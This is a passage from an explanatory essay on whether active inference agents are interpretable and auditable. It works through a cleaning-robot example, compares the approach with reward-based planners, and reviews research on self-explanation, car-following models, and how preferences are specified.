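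Suppose a second level of the robot's model halved the precision on the camera. In the usual formulation, that means raising each entry of A to the power 0.5 and rescaling, so the robot would treat a camera that is right 95% of the time as if it were right 81% of the time. After a reading of "no mess seen", its belief that the room is dirty would then be 0.67 instead of 0.32. An explanation that mentioned only the camera's reading would leave out the main reason for cleaning, which is the lowered precision. In this design, the second level holds that precision, where the agent can use it.

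Albarracin and colleagues use "transparent" and "opaque" in almost the opposite way from how an auditor would. They call a process "transparent" when the agent looks through it without noticing it, as one sees a tree through a clean window. The upper levels make a process "opaque", so that the agent can notice the process itself.

The second level uses its own likelihoods and priors to infer the first level's beliefs instead of copying them into a report, so it can get those beliefs wrong. A simulation by Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo shows this happening.

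Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, placed an agent in a T-shaped maze like the one Wilson and colleagues later used. The reward was in the left or right arm, and a cue in the third arm indicated which one. The agent had a fast level for moves and words, and a slow level that tracked whether it was time to solve the maze, listen to a question or answer one. The slow level also stored the first move, the second move and the location of the reward.

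The agent began by treating left and right as equally likely locations for the reward. It went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and went there. When Parr and Pezzulo asked it to explain the first move, it replied that it had not known where the reward was and had explored by going to the cue. When they asked about the second, it replied that it had known where the reward was and had gone to the right arm to find it. Both answers agree with the beliefs the researchers recorded during the run.

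The agent produced them by a less impressive method, filling each gap in fixed sentence patterns with the word that its current beliefs made most probable. Parr and Pezzulo had written the link between moves and reasons into the model beforehand, so that a first move to the cue went with "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". The agent did not look up the expected free energies that made the cue attractive. If a designer had given it only a habit of visiting that arm, it would have given the same answer for the same move, and the answer would have been false. The answer is therefore a correct guess from the agent's record of what it did, not a faithful explanation.

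Parr and Pezzulo's working hypothesis is that "insight is confabulation", constrained to a greater or lesser extent by data. To see what happens without data, they questioned an agent that had never been through the maze and gave it two chances to answer. Its first answer made no sense, because it claimed that it hadn't known where the reward was but had gone straight there. It then treated its own words as evidence and gave a consistent second answer, in which it said it had guessed where the reward was and guessed wrong.

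The agent could not reply "I don't know". Parr and Pezzulo say that adding this option would be useful, but warn that it would not be simple, because people are themselves poor at judging what they know. The agent's speech affected its beliefs in the normal run as well as in the broken case. In the normal run, it became surer of where the reward had been when it heard itself say so.

In a follow-up, *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) gave the same kind of agent a memory and then impaired it. The agent had to choose between two paths home, one of them flooded, and a signpost behind it showed which to take. They introduced four faults to imitate kinds of memory loss in patients, each by making one connection in the model less precise. With one of these faults, the agent replayed its walk accurately but lost track of the question. When asked about its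 first move, it described its second fluently and correctly.

A user who heard only that sentence would have had little reason to doubt it. Parr and colleagues could see the fault because they had plotted the agent's beliefs at every step. The plot shows that the agent remembered the walk well but was uncertain about the question. In the maze, the record shows that the agent was unsure of its moves while it confidently described them. For these agents, checking the self-report means reading the model, so the passenger who wanted a sentence still depends on somebody who can read the plots, even if a language model improves the phrasing.

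### Repairing an agent by reading it

Stronger evidence that reading a model is useful would be a case in which somebody found a fault by reading one and corrected it. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) come closest in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*. Their model is only half hand-built, because they chose its structure, with 20 hidden states and 15 possible actions, but fitted its 7,670 parameters to recordings of cars following one another on a Chinese highway. They had 1,254 recordings, averaging 14 seconds, and held back three in ten for testing.

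Wei and colleagues could plot what the average driver seemed to want because their fitted model keeps preferences separate from beliefs. The most preferred situation is a gap of 18 metres to the car in front, with both cars at the same speed. A traffic engineer can recognise and dispute that number, but could not look it up in the neural networks trained for comparison.

Wei and colleagues caution that the 18-metre figure depends on what they assume about drivers' beliefs. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a driver who wants a short gap from one who wants a long gap and believes it is about to open up, because both follow closely. Infinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the recordings equally well, so they added a term to the fitting that favours beliefs that predict the traffic accurately. The 18 metres is therefore the gap these drivers want if their expectations about traffic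 are roughly right. For a driver with badly wrong expectations, the same procedure would infer the wrong desires. The cleaning robot doesn't have this problem, because someone typed the 0.9 into C and the auditor doesn't have to infer it.

The fault was a crash in one simulated run, where the model began to brake correctly and then hit the car in front. Wei and colleagues replayed its beliefs and saw that they stopped responding about 1.6 seconds into the run, although the car ahead was looming ever faster. The recordings contained no crashes, so none of the model's 20 states represented an imminent crash. The team kept the fitted preferences but replaced the fitted beliefs about how traffic moves with simple physics, in which the car ahead keeps a constant speed. As they had predicted, the new version avoided every crash in the same scenarios, though more of its runs strayed far from what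 the human drivers had done.

Inspection succeeded here, since the researchers formed a diagnosis from the agent's beliefs and acted on it, and the car stopped crashing as they expected. The result is weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, because they changed more than the beliefs. The repaired version also used a different planning method, looked only 0.6 seconds ahead where the original could look up to 3, and treated the preferences as a reward with no term for ambiguity, so strictly speaking it no longer chose its actions by expected free energy. Any of these changes might have contributed.

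The model was also harder to read than the word "labels" suggests. Wei and colleagues named the actions in their plots but not the 20 hidden states, because each state stands for a mixture of distance, relative speed and looming. They had to work out what a state meant from the observations that went with it. Writing the cleaning robot's model by hand gave its parts names, but fitting this model left some of its parts without them.

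Wei and colleagues note that interpretability has no established measure, and they rely on two informal standards: how easily a person can connect the model's inputs to its outputs, and whether a person can trace its errors to something inside it. They judge both themselves. Highway drivers supplied the recordings, but the modellers read the model, explained the crash and made the repair. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), which extends this family of models with signals for how pleasant and how arousing a situation is, calls the framework "mechanistically interpretable", which fairly describes what it offers a modeller. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's harder test, crash investigators who had no part in building the model would see the belief plots with the run stopped at 1.6 seconds and predict what the car will do next.

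## Does the readability come from active inference or from having an explicit model?

An auditor could read the cleaning robot because somebody had written down its model, and that does not require active inference. Operations researchers worked out how to plan in partially observable Markov decision processes in the early 1970s. Their planner also holds a belief about the hidden state, updates it by Bayes' rule and predicts the result of each action. Its contents differ mainly in having a table of rewards instead of C.

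Machine-learning critics conclude that the explicit model makes these agents readable and that active inference adds little. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Beren Millidge, who did his doctorate on the subject, calls active inference "essentially isomorphic to RL", meaning that it and reinforcement learning can be translated into each other, with small differences in how the two encode goals. He approves of fitting generative models to behaviour but adds that this is "not unique to active inference".

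### The same robot as an ordinary planner

We can test the argument by keeping the robot's A, B and D and replacing C with rewards of 2.197 points for "no mess seen" and 0 for "mess seen". The 2.197 is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, so the two readings are as far apart as they were under C. In the dirty room, cleaning has an expected reward of 1.890 and doing nothing has 0.308. The difference, 1.582, equals the difference in expected free energy, so under the same softmax rule this robot also cleans with probability 83%. An auditor could trace the decision entry by entry in the same way.

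The two robots behave differently when their beliefs change.

| Belief that the room is dirty | Active inference robot cleans | Reward planner cleans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (before any reading) | 83% | 83% |
| 0.32 (after "no mess seen") | 55% | 61% |
| 0 (certain that the room is clean) | 50% | 45% |

Expected free energy includes a term that favours gaining information, and the reward planner's score does not. After a clean reading, the robot is unsure about the room. It would learn more from its next reading if it did nothing (0.442) than if it cleaned (0.206), which pushes the active inference robot towards idling.

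When the robot is certain that the room is clean, the effect reverses. Idling gives it nothing to learn. Cleaning makes it uncertain because it leaves the room dirty one time in ten, and the robot's score improves by 0.206 for the information the camera will then supply. That slightly outweighs the 0.198 it loses because a clean reading has become less likely. The robot's odd preference for cleaning a spotless room therefore comes from expected free energy. The reward planner has an equally explicit model but usually leaves the clean room alone, as most people would expect after reading the model's entries.

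Proponents often say that ordinary reward maximisers lack this drive to find things out. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with the T-shaped maze and its cue. In their version, one top arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000, and the agent has two moves. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000. The reward maximiser expects a payoff of zero everywhere, so its first move is random, and a quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing.

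That reward maximiser ignores what it could do with the information on its second move. A full planner takes this into account. Visiting the cue first guarantees $1,000, trying an arm first brings $2,000 or nothing with equal probability, and staying in the middle has an expected payoff of zero. The planner would never stay in the middle, but it would be indifferent between visiting the cue and trying an arm. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rewards, such as making the loss $1,001, produce the same moves as active inference. They object that a designer has no basis for choosing between $1,001 and $1,005, and that the choice could matter in a complex environment. This is a fair objection to rewards, but it also applies to the numbers in C, since the robot's caution about the vase depended on whether the designer chose 0.001 or 0.05.

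Ran Wei, who led the car-following study and later worked at VERSES, made the comparison more formally in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024). Wei explains that an optimal planner already balances exploring against exploiting, because better information usually leads to more reward later. Standard active inference instead scores fixed lists of actions, as if the agent could not change its plan in response to what it sees on the way. In the maze, every fixed list of two moves has an expected payoff of zero. The information term makes up for this by giving the cue a value of its own.

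Wei proves that this correction helps in the worst case, where an agent using expected free energy falls less far short of the best planner than an agent that scores fixed lists by reward alone. The proof assumes that preferences are strong enough to outweigh curiosity and that every step yields at least 2 nats of information (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms). The cleaning robot can't meet the second condition, because a room with two states can yield at most 0.693 nats. Wei calls the assumptions conservative. He treats expected free energy as a workable approximation to the ordinary planner and does not claim that active inference beats it.

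Sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, plans with the observations it expects to make. Wei finds that its information term is added to an otherwise exact planner and may "distract" the agent from its task. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows that the distraction disappears if inference is exact and preferences become infinitely sharp. Sophisticated inference then maximises reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard scheme does so only one step ahead.

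### Descriptions that fit almost any agent

Some proponents see the overlap as an advantage. They argue that if reinforcement learning is a special case of active inference, the framework can reveal the hidden commitments of any agent. Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "universal" in this sense.

They start with the joint probability P of everything that happens: the states of the environment (s), what the agent observes (o) and what it does (a). They assume that there are only countably many possible histories and that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment would fix everything the agent observes and does. For an agent with past history h, they then prove:

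−log P(a | h) = E[log P(s | a, h) − log P(s, o | h)]

The average is over what would follow if the agent did a. The proof expands the left side with the rules of probability, which leaves two extra terms, one for observations and one for actions, both given the environment. For a precise agent, these observations and actions are certain, so each term is log 1, or zero, and only an expected free energy remains. Less probable actions have higher expected free energy.

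Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences. But P(s, o | h) is just the probability of what will happen, given how the agent behaves. Suppose a bent wheel steers a robot into a vase on nine runs out of ten. A broken vase then has a probability of 0.9 in the robot's "preference model", as it might if a designer had wanted the vase broken. Anyone could write this description without examining the robot's internals, and it would not help them tell a fault from a goal. Wei adds that it remains open whether real environments satisfy the "precise agent" assumption.

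The complete class theorem, a much older result in statistics, plays a similar role in this literature. It concerns decision rules that map observations to actions. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. For example, a robot that cleans only when the camera shows mess is wrong 5% of the time, whether the room is dirty or clean. A robot that cleans only when the camera shows *no* mess is wrong 95% of the time in both cases, so its rule is inadmissible.

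Once we fix how bad each mistake is, the theorem states that every admissible rule is the best one for some prior belief, or a limit of such rules. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the technical conditions and traces the result to work by Abraham Wald and David Blackwell in the 1950s. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that choosing an admissible algorithm is equivalent to choosing a prior. A designer can use the result to reject any rule that no prior would justify.

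The theorem is much less informative in the other direction, when an observer uses it to explain an existing agent. *What is value*, a 2012 paper on replacing cost functions with prior beliefs, states that at least one pair of prior and cost function makes the behaviour optimal, and notes that the pair may not be unique. If the cost function can vary too, even the perverse robot can be described as a rational robot that dislikes clean rooms. A robot with no preferences can also be described as rational, because every rule is optimal when all mistakes have zero cost.

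Two simplified robots show how much this hides. Both have the usual camera and take whichever action has the lower expected cost, with the costs standing in for C.

| | Lenient robot | Strict robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that the room is dirty | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of leaving a dirty room | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of cleaning a clean room | 1 | 1 |
| After "mess seen": expected cost of cleaning | 0.006 | 0.05 |
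| After "mess seen": expected cost of leaving the room | 0.994 | 8.55 |
| After "no mess seen": expected cost of cleaning | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| After "no mess seen": expected cost of leaving the room | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Both robots clean after "mess seen" and leave the room alone after "no mess seen". They would still behave alike with a better or worse camera, because with any given camera their behaviour depends only on the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the losses, which is nine to one for both. An observer could not tell from their choices in these conditions whether a robot expects dirt or is strongly averse to it.

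If the owner now tells both robots that nine rooms in ten are dirty, the lenient robot behaves as before because it already believed this. The strict robot updates to a 0.32 chance that a room that looks clean is dirty. Leaving the room then has an expected loss of 2.89, against 0.68 for cleaning it, so the robot starts cleaning rooms that look clean. An auditor with access to the stored numbers could have predicted the change. An observer who had only fitted a Bayesian description to the earlier behaviour had a good chance of mistaking one robot for the other. The 18-metre gap that Wei and colleagues inferred from highway recordings has the same weakness.

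*Computational psychiatry* (2022) concedes that the theorem could be read as a licence for "just so" stories, but argues that it lets a clinician characterise a patient by the prior beliefs that would make the patient's behaviour optimal. That can be useful for comparing patients, but it is a poor basis for auditing a machine, where the purpose is to learn which computation the machine performs. Steven Byrnes makes a broader version of the complaint in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calling the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology".

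In his commentary on active inference agents, Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, treats goals as a convenient fiction that people use to describe behaviour, and he doubts that modelling them explicitly is a route to general intelligence. His view fits the robot with the bent wheel, whose "preference" for broken vases exists only in the description. It doesn't fit the hand-built cleaning robot, because that robot's C is a stored array that enters the calculation, so editing it changes what the robot does. For an agent to be readable, the quantity that a person reads has to be one that the machine uses, and neither universality nor the complete class theorem can guarantee that.

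### The origin of expected free energy

If both kinds of planner have explicit beliefs and goals, the main thing active inference adds is expected free energy. Proponents have often presented it as a consequence of the free energy principle, arguing that a system that minimises free energy must also expect its own actions to minimise free energy in the future.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this doesn't lead to the expected free energy. They extend variational free energy into the future as directly as they can, averaging it over the observations a policy is likely to bring, and call the result the free energy of the future. It differs from the expected free energy only in using the agent's belief after the future observation instead of before it. The expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected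 information gain, so the drive to explore is there "by construction".

Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but when inference is accurate, expected free energy lies below expected surprise. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by finding something to learn, without making its preferred outcomes any more likely.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predicted future diverges from its preferred one. It keeps the information term and applies to perception as well as planning. The table gives all three scores for the robot, with exact inference and preferences over observations.

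| Objective | Clean | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.207 | 1.789 | 1.582 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.413 | 1.995 | 1.582 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.008 | 1.590 | 1.582 |

The difference is the same in each row, so the robot would behave the same way in this room whichever objective it used. In this example, the free energy of the future is neutral about exploration, because its penalty for information cancels against another term and leaves only the expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues say that it discourages exploration, and the penalty does remain when the preferences are over hidden states. A robot can therefore be curious, indifferent or averse to information, depending on choices that, on this analysis, the free energy principle does not settle.

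Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition from which the four common formulas for expected free energy would follow. If they start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, they can recover all four, some only as upper bounds, but nobody has justified that starting point from first principles. Starting from risk over states plus ambiguity is justified, but lets them recover only two. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2024) likewise calls the right form of the information term an open question for agents built with neural networks.

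Part of the difficulty is that preferences over observations and preferences over states can conflict. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor is right 60% of the time and the agent prefers one reading with probability 0.8. The matching preferences over states would have to be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The cleaning robot has the same problem if its designer sets the preference for seeing no mess too high. Preferring "no mess seen" with probability 0.9 corresponds to preferring a clean room with probability 0.944. Raising that preference to 0.99, which stopped the robot cleaning spotless rooms, corresponds to an impossible 1.044, because a camera that errs one time in twenty can't show "no mess" 99% of the time, even in a room that is always clean.

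Such a robot still runs, and Champion and colleagues stress that coherent implementations exist. But a person who reads 0.99 in C cannot tell from that number how often the room should be clean, which is what the owner cares about. Friston and co-workers have offered a foundation on which the four formulas agree, but it requires random fluctuations to be negligible, which for the robot means a camera that never errs. In applications, they keep the ambiguity term so that agents seek out situations where their senses are reliable. Real cameras make mistakes, so the justification is weakest in the cases where the ambiguity term affects what the robot does.

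Champion and colleagues also argue that the preferences should count as a separate target, not as part of the generative model. On that account, an active inference agent consists of a model of the world and a target, just as an ordinary planner does.

### Different objectives with the same beliefs

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), a workshop paper, comes close to isolating the effect of the objective. It gives agents with different objectives the same world and the same method of exact belief updating. The world is a grid of 25 squares where food can appear in two opposite corners. Food comes and goes at random, and an agent must stand in a corner to see whether food is there. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and an agent that runs out can never move again.

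The active inference agent had almost no preferences. Its preference distribution was uniform over every combination of position and energy, except for a low probability on having no energy. The comparison agent had no preferences. It followed the maximum occupancy principle, acting to keep its future paths as varied as possible. Running out of energy ends all variety, so the agent looks for food when it is hungry, although its objective has no term for food or survival.

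At high precision, the active inference agent settled beside one of the two food sources. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between them. At a precision that gave the two agents similar lifespans and similarly random choices, the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the corners per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. A third agent, which maximised empowerment over five steps, also stayed near one source.

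This result counts against the idea that one can predict an active inference agent's behaviour from its preferences. The agent here rates all 25 squares equally, so its preferences give no reason to expect it to settle in a corner. It does so because food there lowers its risk of starving and because its observations are reliable there. Both causes are in the model, but a person would have to run the calculation to find their effect.

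The precision matters just as much. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised it from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer and the spread of its visits fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, roughly equivalent to dividing its time evenly over 2 squares instead of 15. Its beliefs and preferences stayed the same. An auditor of this agent would therefore need to know the precision as well as the world model, although Da Costa and colleagues write that all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in the world model.

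The comparison does not show that maximum occupancy is a better or safer principle. Moreno-Bote helped develop it, the simulated world is tiny, and the researchers expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where uncertainty is spread over more things. An agent with no written preferences also gives an auditor even less to read.

### The value of a single objective for safety

Proponents reply that the framework's contribution is to unite exploration and exploitation. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) show in *The anatomy of choice* that expected utility and exploration bonuses both "emerge as natural consequences" of minimising the divergence between the outcomes an agent desires and those it can attain. Da Costa and colleagues likewise present active inference as a way to avoid adding ad hoc bonuses to a reward function.

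The information term has some practical value as a relatively simple substitute for exact planning, which accounts for every future observation and quickly requires too much computation. It also gives an auditor a separate number for how much curiosity contributed to a decision. If the robot crosses a room to look behind a door, the owner can check whether it expected dirt there or only expected to learn something. An ordinary planner that looks many steps ahead folds the value of information into its estimate of future reward, so separating it out takes another calculation.

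Even with a single objective, a designer must still decide how much exploration is acceptable. Wei shows that multiplying the strength of the preferences by a factor λ divides the relative weight of information by λ. For the cleaning robot, raising the preferred probability of "no mess seen" from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the gap in log-probability between the two readings, from 2.197 to 4.595. This roughly halves the relative weight of information and stops the robot cleaning a spotless room. A designer who adds a bonus to an ordinary planner sets the same balance with a coefficient that anyone can find and question. In active inference, the entry in C for how much the robot prefers a clean reading also determines how much it will give up to learn something, but the label on C doesn't mention this second effect.

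## Is a preference written as a prior easier to get right than a reward function?

Value specification is the problem of stating what an AI system should want so that pursuing it gives people what they intended. Designers face this problem both when they write a reward function for reinforcement learning and when they fill in C for active inference. The robot that preferred to clean a spotless room shows that a number in C can have effects its designer did not foresee.

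The owner of the cleaning robot would say that the goal is a clean room. The owner also wants the vase intact, the child's half-finished jigsaw left on the floor and no noise at three in the morning, but might not mention these wishes until the robot got one wrong. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the robot also needs a figure for how much noise a clean floor is worth. Few owners have one in mind, and it may change when guests are coming or differ between members of the household. The designer must also define the goal in terms of something the robot can measure, in this case a camera reading, which covering the lens can change as easily as cleaning can.

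A preference can be hard to specify even when the goal is simple. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. The obvious preference is a bell curve centred on the flag, which penalises the car for backing away from it. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, use this example to show that setting preferences is "the same question" as designing rewards. Torresan and colleagues likewise write that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

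### Converting rewards into preferences

The correspondence is exact, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* gives the formula. If R(x) is the reward for an outcome x, the matching preference is

C(x) = exp(βR(x)) / Σ exp(βR(x′))

The denominator sums over all outcomes so that the probabilities add up to one. The positive number β sets how strongly rewards motivate the agent. Taking logarithms gives ln C(x) = βR(x) − constant. The constant is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect which outcome the agent prefers or by how much.

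When β is 1, the rewards that turned the cleaning robot into an ordinary planner (2.197 for "no mess seen" and 0 for "mess seen") produce the robot's C. Rewards of 102.197 and 100 produce the same C. Anyone who can write one of these reward functions can therefore write C, and vice versa.

The scale of the rewards matters more in active inference than in ordinary planning. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behavior of a planner that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. But doubling the robot's rewards raises its preference for "no mess seen" from 0.9 to 0.988, which is enough to stop it cleaning a spotless room. Halving them lowers the preference to 0.75. Whoever writes C therefore has to decide which outcomes are better, the relative sizes of the differences between them, and how large those differences are in nats.

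In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, a theoretical review of how the framework might help people design interactive systems, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) explain that researchers in the field regard rewards as a fixed property of the environment and preferences as part of an agent's beliefs. This distinction may matter for a theory of animals, whose preferences evolved, but a machine's designer supplies both. Torresan and colleagues also note that large applications commonly include the environment's own reward signal among the agent's observations and mark high reward as the preferred one, so C depends on a reward function that somebody else wrote.

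### What the probability form adds

Because the entries of C sum to one, a designer who raises one has to lower another. The target also has an upper limit, because risk falls to zero when the forecast matches C and the agent gains nothing by going further. A reward of one point for every object tidied away has no such limit. The limit can be a drawback, since it is also why the robot treated a 95% chance of a clean reading as worse than 86%.

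The probability form also measures preferences in the same unit as information, so the designer can compare the two before switching the robot on. The preferences for "no mess seen" and "mess seen" differ by 2.197 nats, and one look at the room yields at most 0.693 nats, so the robot would never accept a certain "mess seen" in place of a certain "no mess seen" just to learn about the room. But this guarantee depends on the size of the model. If the robot's model had 1,000 hidden states and its camera could tell them all apart, one look could yield up to 6.9 nats, and the same preference may be too weak.

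Wei says that, in general, to keep the agent from being distracted, the reward it expects to gain from an observation should exceed the information value it expects to lose, averaged over the situations the best policy would encounter. Checking this requires knowing the best policy, which is usually what the designer is trying to find. Wei suggests making the differences in reward "sufficiently high" instead, which is reasonable but amounts to setting them by trial and error.

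A distribution can also express a soft goal, such as the driving models' target speed of about 10 metres per second with some tolerance either side. Murray-Smith and colleagues write that people commonly find preference priors more intuitive to set than rewards. They support this with the architect Christopher Alexander's remark that it is nearly impossible to describe a house that fits its surroundings but easy to name the ways in which one does not. They report no experiment on whether designers make fewer mistakes with priors. Alexander's remark would also support a list of things to avoid, whereas C requires a probability for each one.

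### The outcomes on the list

Those probabilities depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the robot gets a better camera that can tell mud from dust, and the designer splits the 0.1 for "mess seen" equally between "mud seen" and "dust seen". The designer's view of mess hasn't changed, but if this room only ever gets muddy, the risk of doing nothing rises from 1.590 to 2.186 and the risk of cleaning from 0.008 to 0.105. In the dirty room, the probability of cleaning rises from 83% to 89%.

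The designer can restore the old behaviour by keeping the ratio between outcomes at nine to one, which gives 0.82 for "no mess seen" and 0.09 for each kind of dirt. The preference for a clean reading then looks weaker but is just as strong, so a reader can't interpret one entry in C without looking at the whole list. By contrast, adding an outcome to a reward function doesn't change the existing rewards.

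Very bad outcomes are also hard to express as probabilities. A designer who never wants the vase broken might give that outcome a probability of zero, but the penalty is then infinite. If every action carries some tiny chance of breaking the vase, all of them score infinitely badly and the robot can't choose between them. The designer has to pick a small probability instead, and its effect is hard to judge because the penalty is logarithmic. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the outcome look a thousand times less acceptable, but only doubles the penalty, from 6.9 nats to 13.8.

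Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran into this with their food-seeking agent. They set its preference for running out of energy at one in a million. The agent can never leave that state, so planning also needed a total penalty for staying there indefinitely. The penalty consistent with one in a million is 13.8 nats per step, or about 1,382 nats in total when each later step is discounted by a further 1%.

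They tried three values for the total. At 1,382, the agent lived much longer, but it kept to a small part of the grid and behaved almost deterministically when its energy was low. At zero, and with precision below about 2.5, it rated being close to starvation above being well fed. At 100, it survived and explored, so they used that value for the main results.

By the paper's own conversion, a cost of 100 implies a preference of 0.37 for staying without energy. An appendix explains all this, and the choice is sensible for a study of exploration. But reward designers also adjust a number until the behaviour looks right. Someone who read only the preference distribution would see a preference of one in a million for staying without energy, and would overestimate how hard the agent tries to avoid starving.

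### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of C matters. Their agents began in the top left corner of the nine-square grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. They could see which square they were on but had to learn what each move did. Of the 256 possible plans, six reach the goal. There were ten agents for each kind of preference, and each had 200 attempts.

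A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it over several, with more on squares closer to the goal. Torresan and colleagues used each kind with and without goal shaping. With shaping, the agent gets a separate preference for every time step, which gives it a series of intermediate goals. Without shaping, the same distribution over the squares applies at every step.

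| Preference | With intermediate goals | With the final goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Every agent succeeds from attempt 8 onwards | Sharp drop in success around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% succeed |
| Soft | Slower to learn, with occasional failures to the end | Deeper drop around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% succeed |

Among the agents without intermediate goals, those with soft preferences spent 15% of their time on the goal square and those with hard preferences 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of the five steps in an attempt. The difference is small, and with ten agents of each kind it is weak evidence that soft preferences are better. Shaping had a much larger effect, but that is unsurprising, since the designer had already worked out a route and written it into C.

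Shaping reduced exploration. Agents with intermediate goals settled on one of the six routes, while the others eventually found all six and learned more about what their moves did. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that explored more would cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this. They compare shaping with reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where designers add small rewards along the way. In both frameworks, the designer chooses between an agent that follows a known route and one that has to find its own.

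The experiment also revealed a fault that a plain reward would not have caused. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, mainly because the failing plans had low risk. The agents had rarely tried those plans and had not learned where they led.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose C puts 0.92 on the goal square and 0.01 on each of the other eight. One plan is certain to reach the goal on the fourth move, so its first three moves end on squares with a preference of 0.01. The agent has never tried the other plan, and under it expects to be on any of the nine squares with equal probability at each step.

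| Plan | Expected reward over four steps, using ln C | Risk over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach the goal on the fourth move | −13.90 | 13.90 |
| Untried, could be on any square | −16.41 | 7.62 |

A planner that used ln C as its reward would take the plan that works, but an agent that minimises risk would take the untried one. Risk equals the expected surprise under C minus the entropy of the forecast, so a completely uncertain forecast over nine squares subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, from the risk at every step. Even if one of the eight squares stood for a broken vase and C gave it a probability of one in a million, the risk of the untried plan would rise only to 11.71, and the agent would still take it.

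Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, and it partly corrects itself, because an agent that tries the plan finds out where it leads. Two other parts of their agents also limited the damage. A second term in each plan's probability penalised unfamiliar plans. The agents also added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each move, rather than following the most probable plan, so the six successful plans could outweigh a single failing one. Torresan and colleagues also recommend softer preferences as a remedy.

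Trying the wrong route in a small grid does no harm. But Da Costa and colleagues recommended risk minimisation for tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic, and in those tasks a user would especially not want the agent to favour an unfamiliar plan. The preference in this example correctly names the right square. A person who read C would have no reason to suspect the fault, which comes from treating a goal as a distribution to match.

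### Preferences learned from experience

If writing preferences is hard, an agent could learn them. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, suggest this for cases where preferences change over time, where the agent cannot tell types of outcome apart, or where the designer knows too little about the task. The agent learns its preferences by the same kind of counting it uses to learn A. It starts with equal counts for all outcomes, so it prefers none, and comes to prefer those it encounters most often. Sajid and colleagues emphasise that the agent's own learning, not a signal from the environment, then determines whether a state is rewarding.

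Suppose the cleaning robot learns C in this way while it stands in a dirty room. It starts with a tally of one for each reading. After 18 readings, 16 of them "mess seen", the tallies are 17 and 3, so the robot prefers "mess seen" with probability 0.85. It has come to prefer mess because mess is what it usually sees. When it next chooses in a room it believes is 90% likely to be dirty, it cleans with probability 22%, compared with 83% under the C its designer wrote.

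The result depends on the circumstances in which the agent learned. A robot that started in a clean room would learn to keep it clean. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe a later agent by Sajid and co-workers, called Pepper, that develops preferences by interacting with its environment and acts to satisfy them, without external reward. This may be a good model of how an animal becomes attached to its surroundings. But C was the only array that specified how things should be, and the only one that experience could not prove wrong. If a machine meant to serve someone learns C by counting, C becomes another record of how things have been, and the model no longer specifies how they should be.

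### Preferences learned from experts

Shin and colleagues use a better source, expert behaviour. They recorded 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert players and trained a neural network to predict the next observation from the current one. The agent treats this prediction as its preference. Because the preference depends on the current observation, the agent can prefer to move away from the flag early in MountainCar and towards it later.

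They compared these learned preferences with ones written by hand on two problems, averaging 50 runs. On MountainCar, the agent with the written preference barely learned the task, while the agent with the learned preference succeeded. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the written preference worked, but the agent learned more slowly. They did not try a written preference on a third problem, Acrobot, because they found it unclear what the preference should be. Their table and discussion number the experimental settings differently, so a reader has to match the results to the settings by description instead of by number.

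The method did better on both MountainCar and CartPole than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of working out rewards from behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, matched the method on MountainCar and beat it on CartPole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple problems and that learning was unstable.

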